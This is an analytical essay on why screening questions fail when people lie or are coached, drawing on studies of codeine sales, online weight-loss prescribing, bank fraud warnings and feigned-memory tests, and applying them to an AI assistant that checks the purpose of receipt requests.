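Codeine is an addictive painkiller that pharmacies in some countries sell in low doses without a prescription. Staff ask customers what their symptoms are, how long they have had them and what else they have tried. Staff usually can't check the answers, because there is no record of a symptom like a headache.

Cooper (2013), in *'I can't be an addict. I am.' Over-the-counter medicine abuse*, interviewed 25 people in the UK who considered themselves addicted to over-the-counter medicines, mostly codeine. They said supplies were easy to get. Many rotated between pharmacies, and they gave answers that staff would not challenge. Staff often asked questions but seldom disputed the answers.

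Almost all of them had first taken the medicine for a medical reason, when a true answer would usually have got them the tablets. By the time they needed to invent an answer, they presumably knew from experience which answers worked. Being challenged could also make them more careful. One man remembered being confronted once, and after that he started to vary where he shopped and to notice the staff's routines.

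Cooper found his participants through two online support groups, so he interviewed people who already recognised that they had a problem. His study can't show how many others gave up when a pharmacist first questioned them, because those people would have been less likely to become dependent and join a support group.

In a survey of codeine users reported in Pharmacy Magazine's *Study highlights codeine dependence*, 24% of dependent users and 6% of other users said they had gone to a different pharmacy after one refused them codeine. This is a rough comparison. The second pharmacist would normally not know about the refusal.

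Even a complete record of purchases would separate the groups only moderately well. In the same survey, 61% of dependent users had bought codeine from at least three pharmacies in six months, compared with 31% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 2. If 10% of customers were dependent, a customer with that history would have about an 18% chance of being dependent.

#### Pharmacies that ignored the answer

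The Pharmaceutical Society of Ireland (PSI), which regulates Irish pharmacies, tested pharmacy staff by sending mystery shoppers to 250 pharmacies (PSI, 2024). The shoppers said they had a headache and requested a painkiller containing codeine. If staff asked, the shoppers said they hadn't taken any other painkiller. Under the regulator's guidance, that answer should have prevented the sale.

In 149 of the 249 valid visits, the pharmacy sold the codeine anyway. Staff at 52 pharmacies asked none of the five recommended questions, and staff at 49 asked all five. Even if all 52 that asked none made a sale, 97 others asked at least one and still sold the tablets, though some may not have asked about other painkillers.

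Pharmacies made a sale more often when a pharmacist was involved (65 of 89 visits, or 73%) than when none was (81 of 157, or 52%). Counter staff may have called the pharmacist mainly when they were inclined to sell, so this doesn't show that pharmacists are worse judges of requests than counter staff.

The exercise shows that a question can fail because staff skip it or disregard the reply. It doesn't measure how many liars get through, because the shoppers gave the disqualifying answer. Staff can improve, since the share of pharmacies that made the sale fell from 81 of 100 in PSI's *Codeine Specialist Surveyor Report 2022* to 60% two years later. Part of that fall may have come from the regulator telling those pharmacies their 2022 results and asking them to review their practice.

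#### From questions to prescriptions

Australian pharmacies supplemented the questions by recording codeine sales in a system called MedsASSIST. Pharmacy Daily reported that 68% of pharmacies had joined and that they had refused 2% of more than 4 million recorded transactions. The Pharmacy Guild, which released the figures, said there was strong evidence that the system was reducing inappropriate use. But a 2% refusal rate could mean that few requests were inappropriate or that pharmacists missed most of the inappropriate ones.

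For the University of Sydney's *Simulated patient study on the supply of codeine from Australian pharmacies* (2019), researchers sent people posing as patients to pharmacies. They found that voluntary recording had limited use, less than the mandatory system for medicines containing pseudoephedrine, a decongestant. Australia eventually required a prescription for all codeine.

The UK also made codeine linctus, a cough syrup that people could previously buy under a pharmacist's supervision, prescription-only. *Codeine linctus to be reclassified to a prescription-only medicine* (2024), from the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, gives abuse, dependency and overdose as the reasons. According to the MHRA's *Codeine linctus (codeine oral solutions)*, health professionals had already noticed people who asked for it repeatedly. The MHRA still decided that supervised sales were not enough.

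Requiring a prescription doesn't eliminate lying either. In the Pharmacy Magazine survey, 30% of dependent users and 5% of the others had faked or exaggerated symptoms to get one. But a doctor may have the patient's history, and patients usually can't see another doctor as quickly as they can walk to another pharmacy.

### Weight-loss medicines online

An online prescriber who relies on a questionnaire may never see the patient, so someone too light to qualify for a weight-loss medicine can enter a higher weight. The form may show which details matter, and an applicant whose answers are rejected can fill it in again or try another website. Two of Cooper's participants had bought codeine from internet pharmacies and described questionnaires and identity checks as easy to get around.

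The General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC), which regulates pharmacies in Great Britain, no longer accepts a questionnaire alone for certain medicines, including opioids, sedatives, antibiotics and weight-loss medicines (*Guidance for registered pharmacies providing pharmacy services at a distance*, 2025). For weight-loss medicines, the prescriber must independently verify the patient's weight, height or body mass index. The prescriber can do this by video, in person, from clinical records, or by contacting another healthcare provider such as the patient's GP.

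The GPhC specifically rules out a phone call for verifying a patient's weight when prescribing weight-loss medicines. A prescriber could ask follow-up questions and listen for hesitation, but would still have only the patient's word for the weight. For some other medicines on the list, the guidance counts a live conversation as one possible way of verifying the answers. The rule for weight loss may be stricter because a prescriber can see or look up a person's size but cannot see a symptom such as a headache.

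An assistant that asks a second question about the same taxi ride is in much the same position as the prescriber on the phone. To meet a standard like the GPhC's for weight-loss medicines, it would need information from a source other than the user, such as the employer's card records.

Independent verification also makes things harder for honest patients. Some have no regular doctor, and others may not want theirs to know about the medicine. If the prescriber can't verify what a patient says, the GPhC wants the pharmacy to direct the patient to another service that can assess them. An assistant does the equivalent when it sends a passenger back to the taxi firm for a duplicate receipt.

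There is no good measure yet of whether the new rule works. PDA's *GPhC’s latest guidance on online prescribing still does not go far enough* (2025) calls the guidance a missed opportunity. The PDA represents pharmacists, so it has a stake in how online competitors operate. Pharmacy Business' *Pharmacies should increase safeguards in weight loss services* reports that the regulator asked for further safeguards after reviewing inspections and concerns from January 2024 to December 2025.

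The number of concerns rose in 2025, the year the new guidance came out. GPhC's *Weight management medicines and services* (2026) says greater public awareness and joint enforcement probably contributed, so the rise doesn't mean more patients were lying. The count also doesn't measure what share of patients gave a false weight before or after the guidance.

### Bank payments and coached victims

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a scammer persuades someone to send money from their own account. Banks try to interrupt these payments by asking what they are for and showing warnings. TLW Solicitors' *Did a scammer get you to lie to your bank* (2023) gives examples, such as asking whether someone has contacted the customer and told them to pay. The firm also describes scammers who encourage customers to lie about the payment's purpose by saying this will speed it up.

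*Fraud victims refused a refund urged to ask financial ombudsman for review* (Which?, 2020) describes how a scammer posing as the UK tax authority coached a Miss R to give her bank, Lloyds, a false reason for her payments. She made several over two days, some by phone and some in a branch.

Lloyds had warned a customer about scams over the phone, but she complained to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. The ombudsman thought the bank's script was "as much, or predominantly, about limiting Lloyds' potential liability" as about protecting her. Having an assistant's users tick a box to confirm a lawful purpose has the same weakness.

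The ombudsman also thought Lloyds should have asked more questions, because Miss R was sending a large sum to a new payee and had almost emptied her account. Extra questions might have covered things the scammer had not prepared her for. But the bank had a reason to ask them only because its own records made the payment look unusual.

Unlike an employee who invents a taxi ride, Miss R was the victim. Cheap talk theory predicts useful answers when both sides want the same outcome, and she and the bank both wanted to protect her money. She lied because the scammer had deceived her about how to protect it. Her reluctance to deceive offered little protection if she believed the lie would help.

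She also didn't need experience with the bank's questions, because the scammer could give her the answer. Once a group of scammers knows how a bank's questions work, it can coach each new victim before they contact the bank.

The UK's banks, payment regulator and ombudsman don't seem to publish figures on how often scammers coach victims to give false answers. Individual complaints show that it happens, but not how often. They also come from people whose payments went through, so they leave out anyone who stopped after reading a warning.

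UK rules now put more of the loss on payment firms. Since October 2024, firms have had to reimburse victims for up to £85,000 unless the customer was grossly negligent, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Londoners lodge almost 7000 fraud scam complaints*. The *APP Fraud report 2025* (2025) complains that the maximum was originally £415,000 and fell after extensive lobbying by banks. Even so, a firm that must reimburse victims has more reason to care whether its warnings work than one that can point to the customer's answer.

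In a policy paper, Which? called on payment firms to keep testing their warnings and to share standardised data on fraud risks before sending a payment. Shared data could help when a scammer has coached the victim on what to say, because coaching can't change another bank's records. But the proposal isn't evidence of how many scams it would stop.

### Feigned memory loss

People who claim compensation for a brain injury may receive more if their memory seems worse than it is. Clinicians can look for exaggeration with a symptom validity test, which measures how people perform instead of asking whether they are honest. Experiments on these tests give the best evidence about learning, because researchers can randomly choose who receives information about the tests.

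In *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment*, Rüsseler, Brett and colleagues (2008) divided 123 healthy people into four groups. One group did its best on the tests, and the other three faked a brain injury. Of these three, one received no coaching, one learned about the typical symptoms, and one learned about both the symptoms and how to approach the tests. Thirty-three people with real head injuries also did their best.

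Fakers who knew only about symptoms did no better at avoiding detection than uncoached fakers, so the researchers combined the two groups. Learning about the tests did help. On the main test, which asked people to match pictures, the average scores of the test-coached group and the other fakers differed by about 0.64 standard deviations. The table shows how many fakers the test caught at two cut-offs, and what happened when the researchers averaged its scores with those from two other memory tests.

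| Measure | Real patients wrongly flagged | Other fakers caught | Test-coached fakers caught | d′ for other fakers | d′ for test-coached fakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture test, stricter cut-off | 27% | 88.1% | 67.7% | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Picture test, more lenient cut-off | 10% | 62.7% | 42% | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| All three tests combined | 10% | 49.2% | 6.7% | 1.3 | −0.2 |

Coaching reduced the picture test's discriminability (d′) by about a third, but the test still separated coached fakers from real patients. The combined score failed completely to separate them. Coached fakers scored much like real patients on the other two tests, so adding those results hid the difference in picture test scores. A developer who adds several easily learned questions to one good check could make the same mistake.

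The stricter cut-off catches more fakers, but 46% of the healthy people who did their best would also fail it. Rüsseler and colleagues say that a test for clinical use should pass at least 90% of genuine cases. Only the more lenient cut-off does this, and it missed more than half of the coached fakers.

The picture test worked better than the question in the receipt example, perhaps because a coached person still has to produce a convincing pattern of right and wrong answers over 100 trials. A fraudster who knows the accepted answer to a question about purpose only has to type it.

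In this experiment, the information that helped was about the test rather than about brain injuries. Knowing about brain injuries is a bit like knowing why honest people lose receipts. Knowing about the test is more like knowing what the assistant wants to find out, and a screening question can give that away.

The participants were mostly students with no money at stake, and they had their instructions for a week. Real claimants might try harder or have better help. Rüsseler and colleagues cite a survey in which 48% of US lawyers thought they should give clients information about psychological tests, and note that people can also find it online. With only about 30 people in each group, the percentages are uncertain.

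Coaching doesn't always help people fake a condition. In *The Development of an Embedded Figures Test*, people who faked attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) performed about equally whether or not they had coaching, which surprised the researchers. A small study can miss a real difference, but the result at least shows that coaching undermines some tests more than others.

Clinicians can also look for faking in the ordinary tests a patient takes anyway, so there is no separate honesty test to prepare for. *Feigning Adult ADHD on a Comprehensive Neuropsychological Test Battery* compared 151 people told to fake ADHD with 57 adults who had it. With cut-offs that cleared at least 90% of the real patients, individual measures caught between 0% and 64.9% of the fakers. Looking for several unusually poor results together caught about 58%. The researchers say such checks are less vulnerable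 to coaching, but the 58% figure doesn't measure that.

### When questions wear out

The table compares the four cases with an AI assistant that has only the conversation as evidence. Some entries are rough judgements, because the studies rarely measured these conditions directly.

| Setting | How people learn | Cost of another try | Penalty for a false answer | Independent information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
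| Codeine at a pharmacy | Repeated purchases and occasional challenges | A trip to another pharmacy | Usually a refused sale and some embarrassment | Little, unless pharmacies share records |
| Weight-loss medicine online | The form, and earlier rejections | Another form or website | Usually rejection, plus the risk of an unsuitable medicine | Video or medical records, if the prescriber checks |
| Bank payment | A scammer coaches the victim | Another call or payment | The victim may lose the money | The bank's own account records |
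| Feigned memory loss | Lawyers, the internet or earlier tests | Another lengthy assessment | Possible loss of a legal claim | Test performance and medical records |
| AI assistant | The question, earlier attempts or other users | A new conversation | Usually none, though the developer may close the account | Usually none |

The assistant works under the conditions that make questions easiest to get past. A fraudster can try again more easily than a codeine buyer, who has to go to another shop. The assistant also has less independent information than a bank, and the user has less to lose than someone whose legal claim depends on a test.

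These four cases differ too much to show which condition matters most. Penalties alone don't seem to be enough, since Miss R lied even though she risked losing her savings. Independent information looks more important. The GPhC requires it for weight-loss medicines, and Which? wants banks to share more of it. But the codeine survey shows that records can be weak evidence when honest people have similar ones.

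A developer can program an assistant to ask the same question every time and require an acceptable answer before it continues, so, unlike pharmacy staff, it shouldn't skip the question when the shop is busy. Gupta and Tanwisuth's results suggest that building the question into the software is more reliable than telling a language model to ask it.

The developer may also be able to see several attempts by the same user. The GPhC expects online pharmacies to use automated systems that flag multiple orders to one address, one person with several accounts, and orders in different names that share payment details. A developer could similarly flag an account that requests the same receipt three times, each time for a different stated purpose.

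That would make it harder to retry on one service, but it wouldn't detect an earlier attempt on another, just as one pharmacy's records don't show purchases at other pharmacies. It could also flag an honest passenger who rewords his request because the assistant misunderstood him. Developers would have to keep and compare more information about their users, including people who want a private matter left out of their records.

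### Deterring casual misuse

A question that experienced liars can get past may still deter someone who is only half inclined to cheat. None of the four cases separates this effect from everything else that changed.

Cooper's interviews provide some support. After being challenged, some people avoided that pharmacy or visited it less often, and several thought the challenge had influenced them to seek help. One called it a wake-up call. But the man who started to vary his pharmacies had the opposite reaction. Interviews with 25 people can't establish which reaction is more common.

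A pharmacist in *Community pharmacists’ experiences in mental illness and addictions care* describes a similar conversation with a customer who had an alcohol problem, whom she knew from dispensing her prescriptions. The pharmacist knew the woman could buy codeine elsewhere, but explained why she was uncomfortable selling it, and the customer appreciated this. A dependent customer may partly want to stop, whereas someone who invents a taxi ride to claim forty pounds is less likely to want help from the assistant.

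The closest thing to a measure of deterrence comes from Ireland, which issued guidance on codeine sales in 2010. *A mixed-methods systematic review of the prevalence, reasons, associated harms* reports that poisonings involving products with codeine fell by 62%. The guidance also required pharmacists to supervise sales and limited people to three days' supply before a medical review. Either rule could have reduced poisonings even if customers' answers didn't change.

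The same review reports that use and abuse of over-the-counter codeine among patients admitted to psychiatric hospitals fell from 6.7% to 4.2%, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The mystery-shopper visits are another reason not to credit the questions with the fall. By 2022, twelve years after the guidance, most of the pharmacies visited sold codeine to a customer whose answer should have stopped the sale, though staff may have followed the guidance more closely at first.

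In the receipt example, the worn-out question stops only two of the 100 fraudsters. Asking would be worthwhile only if at least eight more gave up when they saw the question and didn't try again elsewhere. Deterring people who had heard about the question and so never asked for a receipt would also be a benefit, but they wouldn't appear in the assistant's records.
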